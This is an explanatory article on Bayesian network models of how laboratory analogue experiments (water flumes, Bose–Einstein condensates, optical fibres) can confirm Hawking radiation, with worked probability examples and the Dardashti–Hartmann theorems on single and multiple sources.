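# Bayesian network models of confirmation through analogue systems

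## Black holes, their laboratory analogues and Bayesian confirmation

Bayesian network models of confirmation through analogue systems describe mathematically how an experiment on one system can support a claim about a different kind of system that nobody can test directly. Four philosophers of science, Dardashti, Hartmann, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg, worked out such a model for black holes in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). In an analogue experiment, researchers study one system in the laboratory, which they call the source system, to learn about a different kind of system, the target system. Researchers who study small or deliberately misaligned AI models to learn about the most capable ones face a question of the same form.

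### Hawking's prediction and its weak spot

A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, light included, and its boundary is the event horizon. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes nevertheless radiate. Hawking treated the black hole as a fixed, smooth, curved spacetime and worked out how a quantum field behaves on that background. In quantum field theory two observers can disagree about whether a region is empty. A field that is empty before the black hole forms turns out, for a distant observer long afterwards, to contain a steady stream of particles. Physicists usually picture this as the creation of pairs at the horizon: one particle gets away and its partner falls in. The particles that get away have the spectrum of a warm body, with the temperature

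T = ħc³ / (8πGmk_B),

where m is the mass of the black hole and the other letters are constants of nature. This heat-like emission is Hawking radiation.

A black hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its mass, so heavy black holes are cold. Bernal, Cortés-Ortiz and Bermudez (2026), in *Analogue Hawking radiation in nonlinear quantum optics*, put a black hole of the Sun's mass at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, with a total output of some 9 × 10⁻²⁹ watts. The cosmic microwave background is at 2.7 kelvin, more than forty million times hotter. Collapsing stars do not leave black holes light enough to be warmer than this background. Hawking saw at once that an astronomical test would need primordial black holes much lighter than any star. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, compares searching for the radiation of an ordinary black hole to looking for the heat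 of an ice cube in front of an exploding nuclear bomb.

Hawking's calculation also faces the trans-Planckian problem. Light climbing away from a horizon stretches to longer wavelengths, and it stretches more the closer to the horizon it began. If we trace a wave back from a distant detector towards the horizon, its wavelength shrinks exponentially and soon drops below the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Most physicists expect the smooth spacetime of general relativity to break down at that scale, and they have no accepted theory of what replaces it. Hawking's method assumes that all wavelengths are far longer than the Planck length, but his derivation relies on waves that violate this assumption.

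Most theoretical physicists believe in Hawking radiation anyway, largely because many different derivations give the same answer. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of derivations would suggest, since nearly all of them take the same doubtful step. (Dardashti and colleagues mention one, by the physicist Steven Giddings, that seems to avoid it.) Because physicists could not observe the radiation from black holes, and the theory depended on an unknown regime, they looked for something else to measure.

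### Unruh's fluid

In 1981, William Unruh proposed a flowing fluid as a laboratory substitute for a black hole. The idea can be pictured as a river that speeds up as it nears a waterfall, with fish that all have the same top speed. Upstream, where the current is slow, a fish can turn round and swim away. Further down, the current reaches the fish's top speed, and any fish that crosses that line is carried over the falls. Sound waves are carried downstream in the same way where a fluid flows faster than sound travels through it. The line where the two speeds are equal is a one-way boundary for sound. Physicists call such a system a sonic black hole or a "dumb hole", where "dumb" means mute.

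Unruh showed that in an ideal fluid, one without viscosity or eddies, small disturbances obey an equation of the same form as the equation for a massless field in curved spacetime. The speed of the flow and the speed of sound take the place of the spacetime geometry in the equation. Because the equations match, one can repeat Hawking's argument line by line to predict that the sonic horizon emits a thermal stream of phonons, the quanta of sound. The parts correspond as follows.

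| Black hole | Fluid |
|---|---|
| Curved spacetime | The flow of the fluid |
| Light | Sound |
| Event horizon | Sonic horizon, where flow speed equals sound speed |
| Surface gravity, the strength of gravity at the horizon | How steeply the difference between the two speeds changes at the horizon |
| Planck length | Distance between molecules |

The temperature of the sound is T = (ħ/2πk_B) × |d(v − c)/dx|, evaluated at the horizon, where v is the flow speed, c the speed of sound and x the position. An experimenter can raise this temperature by making the flow change more abruptly, but astronomers cannot adjust the temperature of a black hole.

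The last row of the table explains much of the interest. Phonons traced back to the sonic horizon have a trans-Planckian problem of their own, because their wavelengths shrink below the distance between molecules, where the fluid can no longer be treated as continuous. For many laboratory media, though, physicists know what happens at short wavelengths. The speed of a wave comes to depend on its wavelength, an effect called dispersion, and this stops the shrinking. Physicists can therefore use a laboratory horizon to test whether Hawking's thermal result still holds in a system where one step of the derivation certainly fails. If it holds in many materials, that suggests universality, meaning that the effect is the same whatever the system is made of.

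In *Dumb Hole Disanalogies*, the philosopher of physics Curiel (2021) lists eleven differences between black holes and their fluid analogues. Curiel considers the most serious to be that a black hole involves two things, spacetime and a quantum field on it, whereas in the analogue a single fluid serves as both. Another is that some high-frequency waves do get back out through a sonic horizon. Curiel does not think that such differences defeat the analogy, but holds that someone has to check that each one leaves the result unchanged.

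### Water, cold atoms and light

Experiments on analogue horizons are either stimulated or spontaneous. In a stimulated experiment, researchers send a wave at the horizon and measure what comes out. In a spontaneous one, they send nothing and look for pairs of excitations that arise from quantum fluctuations alone, as they would at a black hole. The two effects are closely related in theory, so a stimulated result bears on the spontaneous effect. But stimulated experiments use classical waves, so they cannot show that anything quantum took place.

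Weinfurtner, Tedford and colleagues (2010) did the stimulated experiment with water, which they report in *Measurement of stimulated Hawking emission in an analogue system* (*Physical Review Letters*, 2011). They ran a current along a flume 6.2 metres long, where it sped up over an obstacle shaped like an aircraft wing and about 10 centimetres high. From two metres downstream, they sent long, low waves against the current. Near the obstacle, the current blocked these waves and turned them into pairs of short waves, which it swept back. Strictly, this is a white hole, a region that waves cannot enter, but a white hole is a black hole run backwards in time, and the same mathematics covers both.

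One short wave of each pair corresponds to the particle that escapes a black hole, and the other to the partner that falls in. Hawking's theory predicts that the strength of the second relative to the first drops exponentially as the frequency rises, so the logarithm of the ratio, plotted against frequency, should be a straight line through zero. Weinfurtner and colleagues found such a line using nine frequencies between 0.02 and 0.67 hertz, with a slope that corresponds to a temperature of 5 × 10⁻¹² kelvin. When they repeated the runs with incoming waves 50% larger, the outgoing waves grew in proportion, which was evidence against the pairs coming from a nonlinear effect in the water.

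They also pointed out that the place where the waves turned round was not a horizon in the sense that the usual derivation of the temperature requires. According to Leonhardt (2016), in *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation*, a replication found the same kind of scattering with and without a horizon. Belgiorno, Cacciatori and Viganò (2026), in *Analogue Gravity*, accept the finding of several later analyses that the original flow had no horizon, and calculate that a flow of that type should still produce pairs. Strictly speaking, this is not the Hawking effect, because the calculated spectrum is not Planck's thermal one, even if one can assign it an effective temperature, and the proper Hawking partner is missing. The measured line stands, but a line of that shape is evidently not enough to identify what produced it.

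The best-known spontaneous experiment used a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share a single quantum state. Steinhauer (2015) describes the work, done at the Technion in Haifa, in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement*, published in *Nature Physics* in 2016. Steinhauer held a thin thread of rubidium atoms in a laser beam and swept a second laser along it, creating a moving step that the atoms flowed down. Relative to the step, the gas ahead of it flowed at 0.24 mm/s, slower than the local speed of sound of 0.57 mm/s. The gas behind it flowed at 1.02 mm/s, faster than the local speed of sound of 0.25 mm/s.

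A handful of phonons is too faint to detect directly, so Steinhauer photographed the density of the gas and looked for negative correlations across the horizon, where the density at a point on one side tended to be high when it was low at a matching point on the other. If pairs leave the horizon together, such correlations should appear between points that the two partners reach at the same moment, and a band of them did appear after 4,600 runs over six days. Nobody could make this comparison with a real black hole, because half the data would be inside it. Steinhauer then tested for entanglement, a quantum link that produces stronger correlations than classical waves can. Only the high-energy pairs passed. The test assumed that phonons of different frequencies are uncorrelated and that partners are as numerous as the phonons that escape.

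Thébault thought it reasonable to call the result the first conclusive evidence of quantum Hawking radiation in an analogue system. Leonhardt, a physicist who works on optical horizons, examined the published data and had severe doubts. Theory predicts a thermal spectrum only where dispersion is weak, and the condensate was a borderline case. Steinhauer had not measured how steeply the speeds changed at the horizon, so there was no predicted temperature to compare with the inferred one. A straight line fitted the phonon counts almost as well as the thermal curve, and fitted them better if one point was left out. The analysis also used only the data from where theory predicted a signal, so the signal could not be compared with background. By Leonhardt's estimate of the uncertainties, the sign of entanglement was present at one standard deviation but not at two. Steinhauer answered, in *Response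 to version 2 of the note concerning the observation* (2016), that its significance was 5.7 standard deviations. Part of the disagreement seems to come from whether one treats the uncertainty in the phonons' wavelengths as statistical error.

Follow-up work addressed some of this. *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (2018), published in *Nature* in 2019, supplied the comparison of temperatures that Leonhardt had found lacking, and the review *A Brief Review of Quantum Tunneling* (2025) describes the measured spectrum as thermal and in agreement with theory. In 2021 Steinhauer's laboratory reported spontaneous radiation that stayed steady over time. Steinhauer had also announced a "black-hole laser" in 2014, in which Hawking radiation amplifies itself, but other physicists attributed the signal to an ordinary instability of the fluid. His later paper, *Confirmation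 of stimulated Hawking radiation, but not of black hole lasing* (2021), confirmed the stimulated radiation but not the lasing.

Optical horizons are the third main line of work. A very short, intense laser pulse travelling down a glass fibre changes the speed of light in the glass around it, and its leading edge acts as a horizon for a weaker probe pulse. The experiment in *Observation of Stimulated Hawking Radiation in an Optical Analogue* (2018) detected the partner wave in the ultraviolet. With an improved set-up, Procopio, Aguero-Santacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Backreaction of stimulated Hawking radiation in an optical analogue*, found an asymmetry in the ultraviolet spectrum, which they attribute to backreaction, the effect of the radiation on the pulse that generates it. This would go beyond Hawking's calculation, which leaves backreaction out. They concede that other nonlinear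 processes in the glass could produce something similar, and the radiation they measured was still stimulated.

The evidence in 2026 is uneven. Bernal and colleagues say that nearly all the fibre experiments they review belong to the classical, stimulated regime. Urtubey, Lombardo and Villar (2026), in *Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking Radiation*, count the condensate as an observation of the spontaneous effect, and also cite a chain of ten superconducting qubits and a fibre experiment stimulated by a single photon. They calculate that a superconducting circuit could reach a Hawking temperature of 113 millikelvin, above the 73 or so at which its signal would stand out from the noise, but the circuit is still a proposal. The case for spontaneous radiation still rests mainly on the condensates at the Technion. *Ultra-cold atoms as quantum simulators for relativistic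 phenomena* (2025) says there is a good chance that they did show it, which is probably fair. Dardashti and colleagues were similarly guarded, writing that there had not yet been an uncontested and repeated demonstration of the full effect.

### Confirmation and common causes

Even if the experimenters won every one of these disputes, their experiments would establish something only about water, rubidium and glass, and a conclusion about black holes would need a further inference. Some authors take the experiments to confirm Hawking's prediction, but in a technical sense of "confirm" that is much weaker than the everyday one.

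The sense comes from Bayesian confirmation theory, which represents a person's confidence in a claim as a probability between 0 and 1. Let M be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. P(M) is the probability of M before the evidence arrives, also called the prior, and P(M|E) is the probability of M given E. Evidence E confirms M when P(M|E) is greater than P(M), by however little. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability as

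P(M|E) = P(M) × P(E|M) / P(E),

from which it follows that E confirms M exactly when E is more probable if M is true than it is overall. Evidence that lifts a hypothesis from 0.60 to 0.61 confirms it, and so does evidence that lifts it from 0.01 to 0.02 and leaves it almost certainly false. To say how much confirmation there is, Dardashti and colleagues use the difference between the two probabilities, which they call Delta:

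Δ = P(M|E) − P(M).

Delta is positive when E confirms M, negative when E counts against M, and zero when E is irrelevant to it.

With more than two variables, it helps to keep track of what depends on what. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable is a circle and an arrow runs from "parent" to "child" wherever the first directly influences the second. Each variable has a probability given the values of its parents, or a prior if it has no parents. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete combination of values. The missing arrows matter too, because they mean that once you know the values of a variable's parents, you can learn more about it only from variables further down the arrows that start from it.

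Quanta Magazine's *Can Analogies Reveal the Laws of Physics?* reports Hartmann's everyday example, in which smoking causes both yellow fingers and heart disease. The network has an arrow from smoking to each effect but none between the effects, because yellow fingers do not cause heart disease and bleaching them would not prevent it. The following invented numbers describe 1,000 people.

| Group | People | With heart disease | Share |
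|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with yellow fingers | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Smokers without yellow fingers | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Non-smokers with yellow fingers | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Non-smokers without yellow fingers | 780 | 78 | 10% |

In the whole group 140 people have heart disease, so the prior for someone picked at random is 0.14. If this person has yellow fingers, the probability rises to about 0.27, because 32 of the 120 people with yellow fingers have heart disease. Delta is 0.13, so one effect is evidence for the other. The inference goes up the arrow from yellow fingers to smoking, then down the arrow from smoking to heart disease. Yellow fingers raise the probability that the person smokes from 0.20 to 0.83, and smokers have heart disease more often.

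If you already know that the person smokes, you learn nothing more about their risk of heart disease from seeing yellow fingers. Among smokers, 30 per cent have heart disease whatever the colour of their fingers, and among non-smokers 10 per cent do. Yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease only because they are evidence of smoking, so they matter less the more nearly certain you are that the person smokes. In a town where 90 per cent of people smoke, with the other rates as before, yellow fingers would raise the probability of heart disease by less than 0.02. Dardashti and colleagues accept that, in the same way, a physicist who was already certain of whatever links the fluid to the black hole would learn nothing about the black hole, by this route, from an experiment on the fluid.

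## How a shared hidden variable carries evidence between systems

Yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease only because smoking leads to both. A similar argument from a fluid to a black hole needs a factor that bears on both systems and is still in doubt. In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2014, published in a journal in 2017), Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg looked for such a factor without using probabilities. They argued that physicists could confirm Hawking radiation in black holes by detecting its counterpart in several different kinds of laboratory system. They then worked with Hartmann to rebuild the argument as a Bayesian network.

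### The argument in words

A modelling framework is a general recipe for building models, such as the ideal pendulum. It is adequate if its results are accurate enough for a given purpose under given conditions. Dardashti's doctoral thesis sets out the informal argument and lists five premises.

1. The source's framework is adequate for the source under certain conditions. Here the source is a fluid that physicists treat as continuous, without viscosity or eddies, and the conditions are a flow with a sonic horizon.
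2. The target's framework is adequate for the target under certain conditions. Here it is Hawking's framework, a quantum field on a fixed spacetime in which a black hole has formed, and the conditions are the times after the collapse.
3. The two frameworks have equations of the same form, and the match holds under both sets of conditions. Philosophers call this a syntactic isomorphism.
4. We want to know how the target behaves under its conditions, but we cannot observe it.
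5. We can put the source under its conditions, and we find that it shows a certain phenomenon, here a thermal stream of phonons.

The conclusion is that the target shows the counterpart phenomenon, so black holes emit thermal radiation.

The match in equations is between frameworks, not between laws of nature. A pendulum making small swings and a simple electrical circuit obey equations of the same form, although one equation contains a length and the other an inductance. The equations for the fluid and the black hole share a form only in special cases. The argument does not depend on a match between the full laws, which would be the equations of viscous flow for the fluid and an unknown theory of quantum gravity for the black hole.

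The premise that Hawking's framework is adequate for black holes is a problem because nobody can check it by observation. Dardashti approaches this problem by separating two kinds of assumption. Explicit assumptions enter the derivation, such as the assumption that the fluid is continuous. Implicit assumptions are the reasons for thinking the explicit ones safe, and they have the form "this feature of the system makes no difference to the result". An experimenter can build the explicit assumptions into a fluid, but the implicit assumptions differ between the two systems. For the fluid, the assumption is that its molecules make no difference, while for the black hole it is that the quantum structure of spacetime makes no difference. The molecules might make no difference while the structure of spacetime prevents the effect, and the experiment would then reproduce something that black holes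 do not do.

The argument needs a reason, from outside both frameworks and supported by evidence, to think that these implicit assumptions hold or fail together. Dardashti illustrates this with Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law for electric charges, which both contain the inverse square of the distance. If we could test only Coulomb's law, the result could still be evidence about gravity for two reasons. The first is that both laws depend on the number of dimensions of space. In two dimensions both forces would fall off as 1/r, and in four as 1/r³. The second is that the particles thought to transmit these forces have no mass. The weak nuclear force, whose particles do have mass, does not follow an inverse-square law. Physicists know this from quantum field theory, which has plenty of independent evidence and gives them grounds to expect the two laws to hold or fail together, though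 some implicit assumption that nobody has thought of could still fail for gravity.

For black holes, the proposed link is the universality of the Hawking effect. Each analogue experiment simulates a black hole, and each success in a new material is also evidence that the material's fine structure does not matter. The informal argument ends with the bold claim that these experiments can give "a high degree of warrant" to the belief that black holes radiate.

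### Matching equations on their own

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg deliberately did not commit to any theory of confirmation, though not every theory would have supported their argument. In the talk slides *Dumb Holes and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hartmann, Dardashti and colleagues (2017) consider the hypothetico-deductive account, on which a hypothesis gains support when we observe something that follows from it logically. Nothing about a gas of rubidium atoms follows from the statement that black holes radiate, so on this account it is hard to see how Steinhauer's phonons could support that statement. Bayesian theory also allows indirect support, in which a hypothesis and a piece of evidence both depend on a third thing.

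The network has three variables that we have to keep apart, each of them either true or false.

- M: Hawking's modelling framework is adequate for the target, the black hole, under the relevant conditions.
- A: the corresponding framework is adequate for the source, the fluid.
- E: the experiment on the fluid yields the predicted evidence.

Dardashti and colleagues begin with a network in which M and A each have their own background assumptions as a parent, with one arrow running from X_M to M and another from X_A to A.

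X_M → M

X_A → A → E

This network has two unconnected parts. If the experiment succeeds, A becomes more probable, which makes X_A more probable, but no arrow connects these variables to the ones about black holes. M and E are therefore independent, so P(M|E) = P(M) and Delta is zero.

The equations of the two frameworks still match perfectly, but the match doesn't establish that either set of equations is true of its system, which is what matters. *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2015), an early version of the network paper with the same main title as the informal one, says that the match has "no inferential force" on its own. Without further argument, there is no reason to expect the length at which the fluid model breaks down to be connected with the length at which the black hole model does.

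Two systems always share some assumptions. For example, the fluid and the black hole both exist in three-dimensional space. Dardashti and colleagues think such assumptions can safely be ignored because everyone is already confident of them. A successful experiment cannot make anyone noticeably more confident that space has three dimensions, so it cannot support a claim about black holes through that assumption.

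### Adding the shared variable

The shared assumption that Dardashti and colleagues add is the one that the trans-Planckian problem puts in doubt.

- X: ultra-high-frequency physics does not significantly affect the Hawking spectrum.

In the new network, X is a parent of both M and A, which now include the remaining assumptions about each system.

M ← X → A → E

Evidence from the fluid can now bear on the black hole, by going up the arrows from E to X and then down to M. X is a general statement about physics, not an event, so it is not a cause in the way that smoking is. The arrows mean only that the adequacy of each framework depends on whether X is true.

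The 2015 version defined X as the statement that someone has established an argument connecting the two sets of assumptions. The later definition is better, because the adequacy of a fluid model can depend on high-frequency physics but hardly on whether philosophers or physicists have found an argument.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much support passes from one system to the other. The sign ¬ means "not", so P(M|¬X) is the probability of M if X is false.

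| Probability | Value | Why it is not 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) | 0.6 | There are theoretical arguments for X, but the question is open |
| P(M given X) | 0.9 | Hawking's framework could fail for some other reason, such as treating spacetime as fixed |
| P(M given ¬X) | 0.1 | High-frequency physics might matter elsewhere and yet be harmless in black holes |
| P(A given X) | 0.8 | The fluid could misbehave in its own way, for example through turbulence |
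| P(A given ¬X) | 0.3 | This particular fluid might be an exception |
| P(E given A) | 0.9 | The apparatus could miss a real signal |
| P(E given ¬A) | 0.2 | Something else could imitate the signal |

Before the experiment, the probability of M is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

### Theorem 1

According to the main result of Dardashti and colleagues about a single source, Theorem 1, P(M|E) is greater than P(M) if four conditions hold:

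- P(X) is neither 0 nor 1;
- P(M|X) > P(M|¬X);
- P(A|X) > P(A|¬X);
- P(E|A) > P(E|¬A).

They assume that P(X) is above one half because they think the theoretical arguments favour X, but they point out that the theorem holds without this assumption.

In the proof, x is P(X), m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities of M when X is true and when it is false, a₁ and a₀ are the probabilities of A in the same two cases, and e₁ and e₀ are the probabilities of E when A is true and when it is false.

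We first need the probability of a successful experiment if X is true, which we can call s, and if X is false, which we can call t. The experiment can succeed with A true or with A false, so we add the two cases:

s = a₁e₁ + (1 − a₁)e₀ = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

t = a₀e₁ + (1 − a₀)e₀ = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Averaging over X gives the overall probability of success:

P(E) = xs + (1 − x)t = 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.41 = 0.62

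For the probability that M and E are both true, we use the missing arrows. M and E have no connection except through X, so once we fix X we can simply multiply their probabilities:

P(M and E) = xm₁s + (1 − x)m₀t = 0.4104 + 0.0164 = 0.4268

Dividing this by P(E) gives P(M|E) = 0.4268 / 0.62, or about 0.69. That is already the answer for the example. For the general result, subtract P(M) from P(M|E) and put everything over P(E):

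Δ = [P(M and E) − P(M)P(E)] / P(E)

If we write out the numerator using the expressions above, most of the terms cancel and leave x(1 − x)(m₁ − m₀)(s − t). Subtracting t from s in the same way gives (a₁ − a₀)(e₁ − e₀). So

Δ = [x(1 − x) / P(E)] × (m₁ − m₀) × (a₁ − a₀) × (e₁ − e₀).

Under the four conditions every factor is positive, so Delta is positive too, which proves the theorem. In the example,

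Δ = (0.24 / 0.62) × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.108,

and the probability of M rises from 0.58 to about 0.69. On the way, the probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.87 and that of X from 0.60 to 0.74. If the fluid and the black hole had separate assumptions with the same probabilities, A and X_A would rise by just as much, and M would stay at 0.58.

### What each factor means

The difference e₁ − e₀ measures how well the experiment distinguishes an adequate model of the fluid from an inadequate one. It would be zero if the expected signal were equally likely in both cases. The flume experiment shows why this matters, since the predicted straight line seems to have appeared there without a proper horizon. The difference roughly measures what Thébault calls internal validity, which is whether the experimenter is really learning about the system on the bench. The other differences concern external validity,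 his term for whether the result also bears on the systems the experimenter cares about.

The difference a₁ − a₀ is how much the fluid's model depends on X. If physicists had strong independent grounds for thinking that high-frequency physics is harmless in one particular fluid, they would expect the model to work there whether or not X holds in general, so a success would not be evidence about X. Dardashti and colleagues think physicists lack such grounds, because the trans-Planckian problem arises for every type of system and keeps confidence low in each case. The difference m₁ − m₀ is how much Hawking's framework depends on X, and no experiment on a fluid can measure it.

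The remaining factor, x(1 − x)/P(E), depends partly on how uncertain X is. The product x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half and falls to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. Because this product is divided by P(E), a surprising result has a larger effect than an expected one, other things being equal.

Because the factors multiply, the experiment gives no evidence about M if any one of them is zero, and only weak evidence if several are middling. The three differences in the example are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, and their product is 0.28. Even a perfect experiment, which succeeded exactly when A was true, would raise the probability of M only to 0.74, rather than 0.69. To raise it further with this one fluid, physicists would need different assumptions about how X bears on the two systems.

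The signs matter as well. If exactly one of the three differences were negative, a successful experiment would count against M.

Certainty about X blocks the inference, just as certainty about smoking did. We can imagine 10,000 situations in which the variables take their values with the probabilities above.

| Situation | Number | With M true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X true, experiment succeeds | 4,560 | 4,104 | 90% |
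| X true, experiment fails | 1,440 | 1,296 | 90% |
| X false, experiment succeeds | 1,640 | 164 | 10% |
| X false, experiment fails | 2,360 | 236 | 10% |

The share depends only on X, so the experiment matters only to someone who is unsure whether X is true. A physicist with 99 per cent confidence in X would raise the probability of M from 0.892 to about 0.896, which is confirmation by the definition, but a small amount. The argument for X therefore has to be good enough to make the link credible while leaving enough doubt about X for the experiment to noticeably raise the probability of M.

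### How much the theorem establishes

Dardashti and colleagues say that Theorem 1 is not particularly surprising and does not validate their account of analogue experiments. They regard it as a check that the informal argument is internally consistent, meaning that someone who accepts its assumptions can hold without contradiction that evidence from a fluid confirms something about a black hole. The theorem does not show that anyone should accept those assumptions. The arrow from X to M is assumed rather than derived, and a later section discusses the objection that drawing it begs the question.

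The theorem also sets no minimum for the amount of confirmation. Suppose that M had a probability of 0.51 if X is true and 0.50 if X is false, with everything else as before. All four conditions would hold, and a successful experiment would raise the probability of M by about 0.001. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, a paper on the different strengths of analogical argument, distinguishes incremental confirmation, where the probability rises, from strong confirmation, where it ends up above some high threshold. Theorem 1 is only about incremental confirmation. In the main example, the probability of M could not exceed 0.9 even if experiments on fluids established X beyond doubt, because there would still be a probability of 0.1 that Hawking's framework was wrong in some other way. The theorem alone therefore does not justify the "high degree of warrant" in the informal argument.

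M is the statement that Hawking's framework is adequate for black holes, not that black holes radiate. An adequate framework would presumably get the radiation right, but black holes might radiate even if the framework is wrong, for reasons that belong to a theory nobody has yet. We can add radiation to the network as a variable that depends only on M. Suppose black holes certainly radiate if M is true and have an even chance of radiating if M is false. The probability that they radiate is then 0.79 before the experiment and about 0.84 after it. This rise is half as large as the rise for M because black holes would still have an even chance of radiating if M were false.

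The matching equations do not appear in the network. The proof would still hold for two systems whose equations had nothing in common, as long as they shared an uncertain assumption. Dardashti and colleagues accept this, but they think the match serves two other purposes. It ensures that something in the model of the black hole corresponds to what the experimenter measures in the fluid, without which the fluid would not be simulating a black hole. It also suggests that there may be a universality argument to find. In *Bayesian Confirmation from Analog Models*, Beebe and Poellinger (2017) studied a water-wave analogue of the Casimir effect, a quantum phenomenon. They argued that ordinary Bayesian networks cannot sufficiently express the analogical reasoning in such a case, so they used an extended kind of network. Their complaint seems fair as a point about analogy, but it does not affect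 Theorem 1, which is about shared assumptions.

### If the experiment fails

Theorem 1 is about success, but the same derivation works for failure. We replace P(E) by P(¬E), the probability that the predicted evidence does not appear, and the sign changes:

P(M|¬E) − P(M) = −[x(1 − x) / P(¬E)] × (m₁ − m₀) × (a₁ − a₀) × (e₁ − e₀).

With the numbers of the example, this is −(0.24 / 0.38) × 0.28, or about −0.18. A failed experiment on the fluid lowers the probability that Hawking's framework is adequate for black holes from 0.58 to about 0.40. This fall is larger than the rise of 0.11 after a success because failure was less expected. The average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome was, equals the original probability: 0.62 × 0.688 + 0.38 × 0.403 = 0.58. This holds for any choice of numbers, so if a success raises the probability of M, a failure must lower it.

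Defenders of analogue confirmation already accept this in principle. Dardashti follows the conclusion of the informal argument with "Mutatis mutandis for disconfirmation", meaning that the same reasoning applies, with the necessary changes, to evidence against. But most physicists probably wouldn't become noticeably less confident in black hole radiation because an experiment with a tank of water or a cloud of atoms gave a contrary result. They would look for a fault in the experiment, often with good reason.

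Sometimes the apparatus could not have detected the effect. By a formula that Dardashti cites, water forced through a nozzle with a radius of a millimetre should have a Hawking temperature of about a millionth of a kelvin, in surroundings at about 300 kelvin. An experimenter who saw nothing there would have learned almost nothing, because e₁ and e₀ would be almost equal. A more sensitive experiment might detect a real effect 30 per cent of the time and give a false alarm only 2 per cent of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, a success would raise the probability of M to 0.72, and a failure would lower it only to 0.55. It can therefore be consistent to give a success much weight and a failure little. But this requires expecting failure beforehand, since this experiment has only a 19 per cent chance of succeeding. A physicist who was confident that the experiment would work cannot discount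 a failure on the same grounds.

Doubtful data differ from a negative result. If Leonhardt's criticisms of the condensate experiment were entirely right, the experiment would have left the question open rather than produced ¬E, and the probability of M would return to 0.58, not fall to 0.40.

If a sensitive, repeated measurement, in a medium that physicists thought they understood, found a spectrum clearly different from Hawking's, one could still blame peculiarities of the medium that black holes lack. In the network, this means that A could easily be false even if X is true, which lowers a₁ towards a₀. That may well be correct for some materials. But it weakens the evidence from a success in the same material by the same factor as the evidence from a failure, apart from the change in P(E), and one has to settle on it before seeing the result.

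Some physicists think analogue experiments provide no evidence about black holes, whether they succeed or fail. Hartmann and colleagues quote Daniel Harlow, who considered the condensate experiment an amusing piece of engineering that "won't teach us anything about black holes". In the network, Harlow's position amounts to setting one of the differences to zero, most naturally m₁ − m₀, and it is consistent. A physicist who would not count a clean failure in a well-understood medium as evidence about black holes in effect agrees with Harlow, and should not count the successes as evidence either.

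## What several analogue systems add

Physicists have looked for Hawking radiation in water, cold atoms, glass and several other media, and one would expect successes in all of them to count for more than a success in one. To find out how much more, Dardashti and colleagues extend their network to any number of source systems. X is still the parent of M, but is now also the parent of a separate variable for each type of source (A, A′, A″ and so on). Each of these variables has its own evidence (E, E′, E″ and so on).

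### Theorem 2 and saturation

According to Theorem 2, Delta is positive and grows with every new type of source that succeeds, provided the conditions of Theorem 1 hold for each of them. The proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if X is true than if X is false. In the running example, an experiment succeeds with probability 0.76 if X is true and 0.41 if X is false, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.41, or about 1.85. No arrows connect the sources to one another. Once we fix X, we can therefore multiply their probabilities, and the likelihood ratios multiply as well. If L is the combined ratio, the one-source formula becomes

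Δ = x(1 − x)(m₁ − m₀)(L − 1) / (xL + 1 − x).

Each success multiplies L by a number greater than one, and Delta rises whenever L does. But Delta does not rise forever. When L is very large, the terms without L hardly matter, L cancels, and Delta approaches

(1 − x)(m₁ − m₀) = (1 − P(X)) × [P(M|X) − P(M|¬X)].

Dardashti and colleagues call this the saturation point. In the running example it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The table assumes every source is as good as the fluid we started with.

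| Successes | L | Probability of X | Probability of M | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 6.37 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.277 |
| 10 | 479 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.319 |

The limit exists because the experiments bear on M only through X. At most, they can establish X, which would bring the probability of M to the earlier ceiling of 0.9.

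Dardashti and colleagues plot the curve for a gap of 0.8 between P(M|X) and P(M|¬X), with each success multiplying L by 1.9. They report that if the prior for X is above one half, three or four successes can be enough to reach saturation. This is slightly overstated. With their numbers and a prior of 0.6, Delta is at 78 per cent of the limit after three successes and 88 per cent after four. Still, most of the gain comes early, and physicists already have about three or four media to work with. For people who start out doubting X, the limit is higher and Delta approaches it more slowly. At a prior of 0.1, the limit in the running example is 0.72, and the first success adds only 0.06, the second 0.08 and the third 0.11.

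Defenders of analogue confirmation have sometimes made bolder claims. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018), a critical paper, quotes an earlier statement that successes across many media can amplify the confirmation "very quickly" and that the support can be "conclusive". The theorem supports the claim about speed, at least for someone who already leans towards X, but not the claim that the support can be conclusive. Dardashti and colleagues themselves write that even an extraordinarily large range of experiments would not conclusively confirm Hawking radiation in black holes.

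### Media that stand or fall together

The limit of 0.32 holds only if L grows without bound. The published proof shows that L increases with every source and then assumes that L goes to infinity, which does not follow. Suppose the first source has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the second 1.25, the third 1.125, and so on, with the excess over one halving each time. L rises with every success but never passes 2.39, and Delta never passes 0.146. Something like this could happen if physicists used their best media first and each later one was much less informative. If every ratio is at least some fixed number above one, even 1.01, L does grow without bound and the limit holds.

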